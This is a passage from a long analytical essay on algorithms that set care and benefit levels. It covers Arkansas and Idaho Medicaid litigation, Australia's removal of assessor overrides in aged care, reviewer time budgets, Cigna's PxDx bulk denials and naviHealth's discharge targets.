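The formula came from interRAI, an international network of researchers who design standard assessments for people who need care. It sorts people into Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs, whose members should cost roughly the same to care for. Legal Aid's guide lists some of the answers that counted, including treatments such as dialysis, diagnoses such as multiple sclerosis, and the help a person needed to turn over in bed, get on and off the toilet, and eat. Nurses generally scored the need for help from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent).

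The Arkansas Department of Human Services (DHS) assigned a fixed number of weekly hours to each of the 23 groups. The maximum was 81, but by September 2016 nobody had qualified for it. That November, only 158 people were in the group that got 46 hours. DHS admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it had used to set the hours.

The state nurse formally remained in charge of a client's plan of care. Manual pages in the 2015 rulemaking packet, which opens with a form completed by the senior official Craig Cloud (Cloud, in *Financial Impact Statement*), allowed only her to revise the plan. But the client's group determined the hours, so she was responsible for the plan without being able to choose the most important number in it.

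A DHS review in May 2016 found that 47% of clients, about 4,000 people, had lost hours. According to Legal Aid, the department provided no data on the size of the cuts or on how much other clients had gained. Around 100 people came to Legal Aid within a year. Most had been getting at least 40 hours and had lost 20% to 60% of them. People with large cuts are more likely to look for a lawyer, so these losses may not be typical, but they show that the formula sharply reduced help for some people with severe disabilities.

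### One point or one missing diagnosis

When each group has fixed hours, a small difference in scoring can greatly change the hours of a client near the boundary between two groups. In an invented example, the formula adds up a client's scores for four activities. A total of 11 puts her in a group with 40 hours a week, and a total of 10 puts her in a group with 30. The nurse watches her get on to the toilet and must choose between "limited assistance", which scores 3, and "extensive assistance", which scores 4. Either answer is defensible, but if the nurse chooses 3, the client gets 10 fewer hours a week.

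Before 2016, a nurse who was unsure could have settled on 35 hours, but the formula removed that option. Nurses did not know how the formula worked, so she could not have known that the answer mattered so much. A 2021 press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, also describes how a single point could change a person's care.

The company that implemented the software also failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which reduced the hours of hundreds of people, according to The Markup (2020). Advocates discovered this only during a lawsuit. These clients' results would have been wrong even if a nurse had recorded all their answers correctly. In a federal trial in 2016, DHS's software and the founder of the RUG system produced different results for the same client.

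DHS could not easily find such errors itself. The formula ran to 16 pages, and Cloud and other senior officials testified that they did not understand it and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it. Clients could appeal, but Tech Policy Press' *Automation and the Fight for Care* points out that winning an appeal does not change the algorithm, so the next person has to appeal too.

### The Ledgerwood case

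In January 2017, seven clients, including Bradley Ledgerwood, sued DHS in state court. They alleged that the switch from nurses to an algorithm had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. Their legal argument, however, was that DHS had not properly notified the public before making the change.

In the financial impact statement, Cloud wrote that the new rule was meant to merge the two home care programmes and pay providers more. Cloud did not mention RUGs or any change in how the state would set hours, and forecast $25.1 million in extra spending in the first full financial year. The statement therefore gave clients no reason to expect cuts.

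The court temporarily barred DHS from reducing the seven clients' hours under the formula, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in November 2017. It agreed that the clients faced irreparable harm and would probably win, and held that they did not have to appeal within the department first. On 14 May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that DHS's notice did not disclose the nature and significance of the change. He barred the department from using the formula for anyone until it properly adopted the rule. Arkansas DHS's *Court Ordered Information* also lists these dates and rulings.

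DHS responded with an emergency rule, which state legislators approved the same week. Griffen suspended it, called it "deliberate and calculated disobedience" and held the department in contempt, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The state Supreme Court later overturned the contempt finding. DHS also adopted a new rule through the ordinary procedure. That rule took effect on 1 October 2018, and Griffen's court lifted the ban. Justice Shawn Womack then wrote the opinion dismissing the department's remaining appeal as moot (Womack 2019, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*).

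The clients had won, but the legal basis for their win allowed the state to bring back an algorithm if it gave proper notice. None of these rulings depended on whether the formula measured need accurately or whether a nurse should decide.

### Idaho's budget formula

Idaho's case did concern the quality of the tool. About 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities each got an annual budget for their care. An assessor working for a contractor visited the person, filled in a form of about six pages and typed the answers into a computer. The software started with a fixed sum, called the constant, and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) gives part of one woman's calculation for 2011–12:

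$24,476.75 (constant) − $3,190.68 (age) + $8,881.87 (living situation) = $30,167.94

Further answers then raised or lowered this figure. For help using the toilet, for example, the assessor chose one of four levels, and the software supplied the price.

The participant then drew up a plan of services that had to fit the budget, and a state care manager approved or refused it. A person still made a formal decision, but only after the software had set the limit. When participants sued over unexplained cuts made in 2011, Idaho argued that calculating a lower budget did not deprive anyone of property or trigger the right to a hearing, according to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015). The federal appeals court held that participants had a property interest in their benefits and that a reduction deprived them of it.

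In March 2016 the district court examined how Idaho had built the formula. The state started with 3,512 participant records from 2009 and 2010 and threw out about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Of the rest, 643 had an ID number that matched nothing in the state's systems, and others had missing or absurd entries, including a $24 million budget for one person. The statistical software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original number. (The court put the loss at 66%, which fits only if the first 1,300 are left out of the starting total.) One region was substantially under-represented.

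Idaho replied that 733 records were still a statistically significant sample. But a large enough sample can still be unrepresentative, and the court reasoned that so many known errors suggested there were others. Idaho's staff estimated that the budget would be inadequate for 10% to 15% of participants, or roughly 360 to 540 people. The state knew it needed to recalculate the formula every year but had not done so, and it had never checked how many people had budgets that were too small.

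Idaho had also abolished an effective check on the software. Participants had been able to ask for a reconsideration, in which a person reviewed the software's figure, and 62% of these reviews had ended in a higher budget. People with inadequate budgets were presumably the most likely to ask, so the formula was not necessarily wrong for 62% of all participants.

The remaining procedure was much weaker. Either of two programme managers could raise a budget, but only if the person's "health and safety" required it, which nobody had defined. Hearing officers could not change a budget. Participants could not use the scoring booklet as evidence at a hearing, because its publisher held the copyright and wanted it kept confidential. Nearly 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and one service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the notice.

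The court held that Idaho had violated the constitutional right to due process, which requires fair procedures before a state takes away someone's property. It found the appeals inadequate and the tool so unreliable that it deprived people of benefits arbitrarily. The court ordered Idaho to define "health and safety", give reasons for refusals, make the booklet usable in appeals, and ensure each participant had a competent helper before confirming a cut. Idaho also had to work with the participants' lawyers on a better formula and test it regularly. The court did not require Idaho to let assessors set budgets themselves.

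The parties settled later in 2016, and Idaho agreed to develop a new system. The state considered another commercial assessment, whose publisher barred Medicaid recipients from seeing the manual. According to the ACLU of Idaho, which represents the participants, a federal magistrate judge ruled that withholding the manual throughout the process "defies logic". In 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed things up. ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* still describes the state as having no fair replacement in place.

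### Why averages make poor entitlements

A government can use RUGs to estimate what care for a certain type of patient usually costs, which helps it pay providers with many patients. Suppose a home care agency has 100 clients in one group, of whom 50 need 24 hours a week and 50 need 40. If the state pays the agency for 32 hours per client, the agency has 3,200 hours a week, enough to give every client the hours they need. But if the state entitles each client to 32 hours, the clients who need 40 are each 8 hours short, and they can't use the 8 extra hours that each of the others gets.

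In its defence, Idaho pointed out that participants spent, on average, less than their budgets allowed. The court accepted that this could be true while hundreds of people had inadequate budgets.

Past costs are an imperfect measure of need. The state spends little on a man whose sister gave up work to look after him, or on a woman who went without help because no aide was available. A formula fitted to their records will predict low costs for people like them, even those who need a lot of care.

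Even a perfect description of someone's needs does not determine how much help the state should pay for. An assessment can show that a client needs someone to lift him out of bed, but whether he should then spend the afternoon in bed or in a chair depends on how much the state is willing to spend and what it considers an acceptable life. Arkansas made that choice when it assigned hours of care to each group, and after it lost the underlying data, nobody could check how it had set the hours.

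### Were the nurses inconsistent?

Arkansas presented the formula as a remedy for subjective decisions. According to the state's Department of Human Services, the federal Medicaid agency approved the merged programme on the understanding that the state would start using "an objective tool" to allocate hours. The concern about subjectivity is reasonable, because when a programme's budget is limited, a nurse who gives extra hours to a client with a forceful relative can leave fewer for someone else.

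Neither DHS's account nor Cloud's financial statement contains evidence that nurses treated similar clients differently. DHS could have checked, because from 2013 to 2015 nurses asked the long list of questions and still set the hours themselves. It could have compared the hours that different nurses gave to clients with nearly identical answers. One inconsistency is documented, but the nurses did not cause it. A client aged 64 and a client aged 66 with the same needs had limits eight hours apart, which the state could have fixed just by merging the programmes.

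When the software worked, the formula gave the same hours for the same answers, but two nurses could still record different answers for the same person. Legal Aid warned clients that nurses sometimes rushed the assessment or recorded people as more capable than they were. In Idaho, assessors copied scores by hand from many pages onto worksheets, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. DHS could have kept the nurses' discretion and used the groups to find unusual allocations, asking a nurse to explain why her client got 50 hours when similar people got 30.

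### What states use in 2025 and 2026

Arkansas now uses a different assessment and sorts people into tiers. Hill (2025), in *Updates to the Personal Care and Arkansas Independent Assessment Provider Manuals*, sets out the rules, describing them as current practice. A registered nurse carries out the assessment. People who qualify for the home care programme then fall into one of three levels according to their need for physical help with mobility, eating and toileting. "Intensive" requires a score of 3 in all three categories, and "intermediate" in two. Everyone else is "preventative". (Some specific problems, such as being unable to empty a catheter bag, also count as a 3.)

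One answer can still change a person's level of care. Someone who scores 3 for mobility, 3 for toileting and 2 for eating is at the intermediate level, and one more point for eating would move them to intensive. Someone who scores 2 in all three is at the preventative level, the lowest, despite needing help with all three activities. A person who scores 3, 3 and 0 has the same total but is one level higher. A state office makes the final decision on eligibility.

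For personal care, a separate Medicaid benefit, the state uses written Task and Hour Standards to calculate how many hours the necessary tasks should take. According to Acentra's *Personal Care Services* (2025), the contractor Optum assesses people and applies the standards to adults, while Acentra applies them to anyone aged 20 or under and processes the requests. These standards should be easier to challenge than a RUG, because a client can dispute the time allowed for a bath.

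Arkansas has proposed to give nurses a larger role in personal care again. Under Hill's proposal, planned for 1 April 2026, nurses working for care providers would take over assessments from the single contractor, and the client's doctor would prescribe the care. The state expected to save about $6.2 million a year. The nurses would have a reason to assess generously, because their employers sell the hours. However, the state would keep prior authorisation and a cap of 64 hours a month, which only young people could exceed.

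Other states have recently had similar problems. Arizona introduced a new home care assessment tool on 1 October 2025. Just over two weeks later, the governor announced emergency rulemaking, and the state restored children's hours to the level of their last assessment under the old tool, according to Arizona DES's *Assessment Guidance Update* (2025). Arizona's Medicaid agency, AHCCCS, also created an exception process for children with extraordinary needs. Families wanted the process to be more flexible, but the federal government decided this would require a formal waiver.

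In 2025 Nebraska began using interRAI assessments to set funding levels for people with developmental disabilities. Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed* reported that nearly 600 people had their funding cut. The state replied that 717 more people had gained access to services since the change, which accompanied an effort to clear a long waiting list. Such access matters to families who had been getting no services.

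Nicholas Bessey was among those who lost money. His annual budget fell 35%, from $194,279.86 to $126,437.19. Legal Aid of Nebraska's *Nebraskan with Disabilities Backed by Four Nonprofits Sues State* (2026) says his condition had not improved. At a hearing, he disputed several of the recorded answers, including those on his medication and help with meals. He lost because he had not shown that changing any answer would alter his funding level, according to his court petition, published by the National Health Law Program (2026). Such an appeal tests whether corrected answers would put him in a different group, but not whether $126,437.19 buys the care he needs.

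Nebraska Public Media's *Developmental disability advocates seek fresh takes on policy* (2026) reported that none of the 230 appeals filed in Nebraska had succeeded by May 2026. That figure somewhat overstates how rigid the system was, because the state says it adjusted some results before a hearing and the families then withdrew their appeals. In April lawmakers passed a bill requiring a supervisor to review any assessment that lowers a person's level. On 31 August, more than a year after it began using the tools to set these budgets, the state announced that it would seek an independent firm to evaluate its use of them (Nebraska DHHS's *DHHS to Pursue RFP Process for interRAI Evaluation* (2026)).

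## Australian aged care and the withdrawal of the power to override

In Arkansas, nurses stayed responsible for care plans even though they could not set the hours. Australian officials who approve home care for older people have been in a similar position since 1 November 2025. They formally decide each person's funding level, but the law requires them to accept the level an algorithm calculates. In an early trial of the same tool, assessors could override it.

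### From an interview to a funding level

Support at Home is a national programme that pays for help such as nursing, showering and cleaning. When an older person applies, an assessor from an organisation contracted by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing first interviews them. The interview can take up to three hours for people with complex needs, and about 24% of assessments take place by phone.

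The assessor enters the person's answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire. It includes 11 clinically validated instruments, which are standard tests of things like memory or mobility, and the assessor uses whichever are relevant. An algorithm then works through three layers, according to internal papers released under freedom of information law as the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026):

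1. what the person can and cannot do;
2. how well the person's needs are already being met;
3. "compounding factors" that make the person's situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities and support.

The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers but not the third, which consists of regression equations (formulas fitted to past data that give each factor a weight).

The algorithm places the person in one of eight ongoing Support at Home levels, refers them to a more basic programme or classifies them as ineligible. The levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority for Support at Home.

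Assessors can also type notes in free-text fields, but the algorithm does not use them. Suppose an 82-year-old man says he showers by himself, and his daughter adds that he has fallen twice and now waits until she visits. If the assessor can record her account only as a note, it will not affect his funding. Officials told a Senate hearing that the notes help the assessor write a support plan. But the assessor writes the plan after learning the funding level, so the notes can influence only how the man spends the money.

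The file then goes to an assessment delegate, who has the legal power to decide. Under the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care assessor portal User Guide 10* (2026), delegates with clinical roles can approve every type and level of service, while others can approve only entry-level help, equipment and home modifications.

### How the override disappeared

Development of the tool began in 2020. In 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which actors played older people and assessors could override the algorithm, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a report on the Senate hearing. A three-month national trial began in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments, which the department wanted so it could build its classification system.

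The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data before the system's planned introduction in July 2024. It mainly considered whether the data was good enough to build a system that would run alongside funding assessments. The review's scope did not include whether the system would work well enough to replace the human decision-maker. Taylor Fry also thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it affect anyone's funding. The review therefore does not support removing the override, though Taylor Fry did not advise against it either.

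The review found gaps in the data. The two incontinence scales and the depression scale were each completed by fewer than 3% of participants, or fewer than about 660 people. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few people met the criteria for these tests. Assessors also rarely tested people's cognition in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to.

According to evidence at the Senate hearing, the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to its 2024–25 budget. Assessors seem to have learned of this much later. HelloCare (2026), an aged care news site, reports that assessors had been told they could apply clinical judgment to the algorithm's results, and that they lost this power in November 2025 without public consultation or an announcement. Lynda Henderson, a consultant who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the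 result a betrayal of what the group had intended.

The released papers are largely consistent with both accounts. The government made the decision in 2024, but in mid-October 2025 officials were still settling how to explain the limits on overriding, and around 20 October they were exchanging example scenarios. The decision reached the people it affected on 31 October, the day before the new law took effect. That day the department issued a revised assessment manual, in which it told assessors not to use the override to change someone's ongoing level, for instance from 3 to 4. Managers phoned the assessment organisations with talking points in which they described the change as a clarification, but also the circumstances for an override as "now limited".

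Officials gave a legal reason for the change. Under the Aged Care Act 2024, delegates decide funding levels according to criteria in the rules, and the department interprets those criteria as allowing only the ongoing level set by the algorithm. In prepared answers, the department said that assessors could not override the result for First Nations people either, but should consider using culturally appropriate tests.

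### A button under contract management

The override function stayed in the software. Assessors could use it to recommend a place in a residential home or short-term help, such as restorative or end-of-life care. The software prompted them for a reason each time.

The department planned to monitor these overrides regularly from 1 November. If an organisation's assessors used the button in ways that did not follow the guidance, the department would raise it with the organisation "as part of our contract management activities". It promised a "supportive and educational approach" while everyone adjusted, and the papers do not mention any penalty. But the organisations depend on the department for their income. In December 2024 the department awarded them five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*.

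The department used contract monitoring to enforce its reading of the law, under which an assessor who moved a client from level 3 to level 4 would have exceeded her powers. The monitoring meant that an assessor who disagreed with a result could not quietly override it. Such monitoring would be troubling if it discouraged overrides that the law allowed.

### What the delegate still decides

At the Senate hearing, David Pocock, an independent senator, asked what delegates were for if they could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary at the department, replied that they were a "check and balance" who made sure assessors had filled in the tool properly. She said the assessor's decision was "to run the algorithm" and confirm that the answers accurately represented the person.

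Delegates can usefully check the assessor's answers. If an assessor records that a woman walks unaided and another part of the file mentions her walking frame, an attentive delegate can catch the mistake, and the correction may raise her level. But if every answer is right and the woman gets level 3, the delegate has no authority to do anything but approve it, even if both assessor and delegate consider it far too little for her to live safely at home.

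Atkinson's account is hard to reconcile with the Act, under which delegates decide the level of funding. If they decide only whether the answers are accurate, the algorithm decides the level, and the classification is in effect an automated decision. HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn't replace assessors* (2026) quotes the aged care minister, Sam Rae, telling Parliament in February 2026 that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input". That is correct, but it does not address the complaint he was answering, in which an MP had said that clinicians could not override the output.

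The MP Monique Ryan had asked whether the reforms were "robo aged care", Egan (2026) reports in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* finds the comparison with Robodebt unconvincing because an assessor still interviews the older person. This difference is important, since Robodebt's designers had removed the people who gathered evidence. Healthed also reports the department's position that the IAT is a rules-based algorithm and not AI. But in both schemes, staff could correct the information but not the rule that converted it into a dollar amount.

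Healthed sees a closer parallel in reforms to the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which appear to be heading towards algorithms whose weights are not public and tools that score disability numerically. In 2021, the agency that runs the scheme shelved its "robo-planning" proposal for template budgets.

Officials at the Senate hearing could not say how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's results. Without overrides, the department has lost a way of learning where clinicians think the algorithm is wrong. It could still ask assessors to record the level they would have chosen, with no legal effect, and look for types of clients where assessors regularly disagree with the algorithm.

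From 29 June 2026 the department let delegates send an assessment back for amendment before making a decision, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Until then, the software locked each assessment once the assessor finalised it. Delegates can now see both the original and revised results. Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called this a "potential workaround" that creates extra work and spares the department from admitting a problem. The new function helps the woman with the walking frame but not the woman whose answers were right. Staff may also be tempted to adjust answers until the level looks reasonable, which would bring discretion back in a form that is hard to audit.

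### Requests for review

A person who disagrees with a funding level has 28 days to ask the department to review it. At the Senate hearing (probably the one on 1 April 2026 listed in Parliament of Australia's *Public Hearings*), officials said the department had registered about 800 requests to review assessment organisations' decisions since 1 November 2025. It had finalised 181 and changed the decision in 24 of them, or 13%.

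A later count in the Aged Care Guide, published while a bill to restore the override was before the Senate, looks quite different:

| Outcome of review | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Total | 541 |

Reviewers changed 24% of all these decisions, or 59% of the 224 they either affirmed or changed. It is unclear which percentage to compare with the earlier 13%, because the 181 finalised requests may also have included withdrawals and requests without legal standing. The figures therefore do not show that people became more successful over time.

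The 59% shows that decisions were often wrong, or at least open to correction, when someone pursued a review to the end. As with Idaho's reconsiderations, it is weak evidence about people who never asked for one. It also doesn't show how often reviewers found fault with the algorithm. Reviewers presumably had to apply the same rules as the delegates, so many of the changes may have come from corrected answers. Some of the 215 people who withdrew may have got what they wanted by another route, and others may have given up.

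The Nationals, an opposition party, said in the press release *Coalition puts the care back into aged care* that review requests had risen nearly six-fold in a year. The new Act and the new programme also began that year, so the algorithm may not account for the whole rise.

### Why the government wanted a fixed result

Greg Pugh, who heads the department's home support division, told senators that the old system had not worked. Assessors had a lot of discretion, and people with similar needs could get very different amounts depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20–25% of the old Home Care Packages at level four, the highest, but up to 60% in some jurisdictions.

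Differences between assessors could plausibly explain a gap that large. But some regions have older and frailer populations than others, and the percentages do not take that into account. To show inconsistency, the department would have to compare people with similar assessments. Pugh also cited A$4 billion in unspent package funds as a sign that some people had been given more than they needed. Some probably had, but people also leave money unspent when they cannot find anyone to provide the care, a problem that retirement village residents reported in a national survey cited in the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026).

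The department also argues that an algorithm shares out a limited budget fairly. But as in Arkansas, two assessors can record different answers for the same person, and assessors also choose which of the 11 instruments to use. According to an analysis published by Aged Care Insite, each instrument has its own error rate, and the errors compound when the tool combines them. Errors can compound, but those from different instruments can also partly cancel out. The analysis's stronger point is that no studies have examined how well the assessments predict the services people need.

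The department often cites the 22,000 trial assessments in the algorithm's defence, while the Nationals report that officials admitted to the Senate that the current algorithm never had a live trial. Both statements can be true, because the trial supplied data for building an algorithm, which is different from testing the finished one on new clients and comparing its levels with those experienced assessors would have chosen.

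The Inspector-General of Aged Care, an independent watchdog, accepts that the government wanted consistency but thinks the tool also rations care. She adds in her submission that the Act's Statement of Rights, which promises older people control over their care, binds providers but not the government when it sets policy.

### The Senate's bill and the Ombudsman's findings

In mid-2026 the Senate passed a bill from the Greens, the opposition Coalition and Pocock to restore the override. The bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believed the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Ageing Australia, which represents providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect results. These examples show that errors occur, but not how often. Because the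 bill covers only underestimates, it would probably raise spending and would not address the generous packages that Pugh had criticised.

The governing Labor Party opposed the bill. Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that Rae promised a government mechanism instead, and that the opposition replied that only legislation could guarantee human review. At the end of October, assessors still had no legal power to replace the algorithm's result.

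The Commonwealth Ombudsman had opened an investigation in April, which the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman's report of 26 October found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably and that public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results. It also found that the department had not complied with the Robodebt royal commission's two recommendations on automated decisions. The second, which called for a body to monitor and audit such decisions, was addressed to the whole government, so one department could hardly have carried it out alone.

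The Ombudsman said that, without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, in one of the released emails, an official had written that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". The official was right that people can follow the algorithm's rules and equations, but outsiders needed access to the equations to do so. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the report, and the Ombudsman could not yet say whether experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

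In its defence, the department cited the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The Ombudsman criticised how the department runs and explains the system but did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, so the tool's error rate remains unknown.

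The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. Whom it helps will depend largely on what counts as exceptional, and Idaho left a similar question open by not defining its "health and safety" test. A route for exceptions is also poorly suited to correcting an error that affects many people in the same way, because none of them is exceptional. An independent review commissioned by the government is examining how the tool sets funding levels and priorities, and it could find such errors. The government plans to publish the review's report in the first half of 2027.

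## Quotas, time per case and the cost of disagreeing with the tool

Australian aged care assessors lost the legal power to override their tool. Other reviewers still have that power but lack the time to use it, or fall behind on their targets when they do. A manager can cause either of these time problems by raising the number of cases per day, without changing the law or the software.

### The time budget

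A reviewer who works 420 minutes a day and has to clear 60 cases has an average of 7 minutes for each. Suppose she needs 30 minutes to review a case properly, by opening the evidence and checking the tool's output against it. She can then properly review at most 14 cases a day (23%), and only if she signs the other 46 without spending any time on them.

A real reading also misses some errors. If it catches 70% of them, and the 14 cases are no more likely to contain errors than the rest, she catches about 16% of all the tool's errors (0.23 × 0.70). The result depends heavily on the number of cases:

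| Cases per day | Minutes per case | Share that can get a 30-minute reading | Share of tool errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 30 | 100% | 70% |
| 30 | 14 | 47% | 33% |
| 60 | 7 | 23% | 16% |
| 120 | 3.5 | 12% | 8% |

Better training helps little when caseloads are high. Even if the reviewer with 60 cases learned to catch every error in the files she read, she would catch only 23% of all errors.

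She could do better by choosing which files to read. If she could find 14 cases that contained half of the errors, she would catch 35%. But she has to choose before reading them, and some of the worst errors look ordinary from outside, as Nora's €1,200 did.

She could also spend 7 minutes on every file. If a skim catches a quarter of the errors, she would find more of them this way than by reading 14 files properly. But she would mostly catch things like a missing document or a mistyped date, and people whose problem shows up only on a careful reading would have no chance of a correction.

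### What promised savings leave for review

An agency often fixes the time budget before the first reviewer sits down, when it estimates how much time a tool will save. Suppose a case used to take 40 minutes and the agency promises to cut that by 80%. This leaves 8 minutes for everything, including opening the file and sending the decision. If a real reading takes 30 minutes, the largest saving the agency can promise while still giving every case one is:

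1 − (30 ÷ 40) = 25%

Nevada, which promised large time savings from software that drafts benefit appeal decisions, faces the same limit. An agency can save more time if the tool makes the reading faster, for example by showing the payslips next to the earnings figure. If that cut a real reading to 15 minutes, the reviewer with 60 cases could read 28 of them, and the agency could promise a time saving of 62.5%. But it would need to measure the shorter reading time before cutting staff.

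### Cigna's bulk denials

The best-known examples of very short or constrained reviews come from two American health insurers. Many states require a company doctor, called a medical director at Cigna, to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

For some cheaper tests and treatments, Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It compares the procedure on a bill with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers that procedure acceptable. If the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes to a medical director for denial. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, from internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches without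 opening patient files, and one former Cigna doctor said that a batch of 50 took only 10 seconds.

Cigna disputes this account. It told the reporters that their work was "biased and incomplete", that PxDx speeds up payment of correctly coded claims, and that patients have already had the treatment before the review. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing setting out both sides' positions in a lawsuit, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

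The time available per claim can be estimated without relying on the disputed average. According to an internal spreadsheet, one medical director handled 121,000 PxDx cases in the first two months of 2022, and former Cigna doctors said that these figures counted denials. If she had worked 40 seven-hour days and done nothing else, she would have had about 8 seconds per claim. That may be enough time to confirm that two codes do not match, which the software had already established, but not to consider whether a patient had an unusual reason for needing the test.

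Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had such a claim. His own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified.

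The savings depended on not reviewing claims like his. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and a doctor looked at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small bills. Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list after estimating in 2014 that it would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. Even at $200 each, ordinary reviews of those claims would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the denials were expected to save.

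Alan Muney, the doctor whose team created the system, said that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, and that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for unneeded care. He may be right about most of the claims, but Cigna had little way to check, since it expected only 5% of people to appeal. Its medical directors also received a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared, which measured how fast they worked but didn't track their mistakes.

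Cigna's customers sued in California in 2023. In March 2025 the judge, Dale Drozd, rejected Cigna's argument that the doctors' sign-off satisfied insurance plans that promised a decision by a medical director. That reading would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", he wrote, as quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. He also accepted that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request could not oversee the algorithm, according to the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. But courts assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true when ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he made no finding about how long the doctors took. He dismissed the customers' claim for the unpaid benefits.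 Three of the six plaintiffs also lost their claims about PxDx, because Cigna produced evidence that it had not used it on their bills.

The case has not reached trial, which the existing schedule sets for 30 November 2027. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed a March 2027 deadline for finishing their arguments on whether the plaintiffs can represent everyone whose claims Cigna denied through PxDx. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

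### naviHealth's 1% target

At naviHealth, the pressure came from a target tied to the tool's output. The company manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide publicly funded health cover, mainly to older people. UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, bought naviHealth in 2020.

Its tool, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of six million earlier patients to predict how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing home. It then gives a target discharge date. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT described two of the resulting cases in a March 2023 story, reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*.

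Frances Walter, 85, had shattered her shoulder, and the tool predicted a stay of 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. According to medical notes, she still could not dress herself or use the toilet without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the 16.6 days when asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". Dolores Millam, who had broken her leg, was predicted to stay 15 days but needed nearly three months. Her bill was almost $40,000 before a judge ordered her insurer to pay.

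STAT later reported that naviHealth had set an overall target for 2023 to keep stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. According to Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, employees felt pressure to follow the predictions almost exactly or lose their jobs. For an employee with 40 patients, each predicted to stay 15 days, the predictions would total 600 days and the 1% margin would be 6 days. One patient who needed an extra week would put the employee over the target unless another patient left early.

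Such a target also removes evidence of the tool's errors. If the insurer stops paying on day 17 and the patient goes home, the records show a stay almost as long as predicted. Comparing predictions with actual stays will then make the tool look very accurate.

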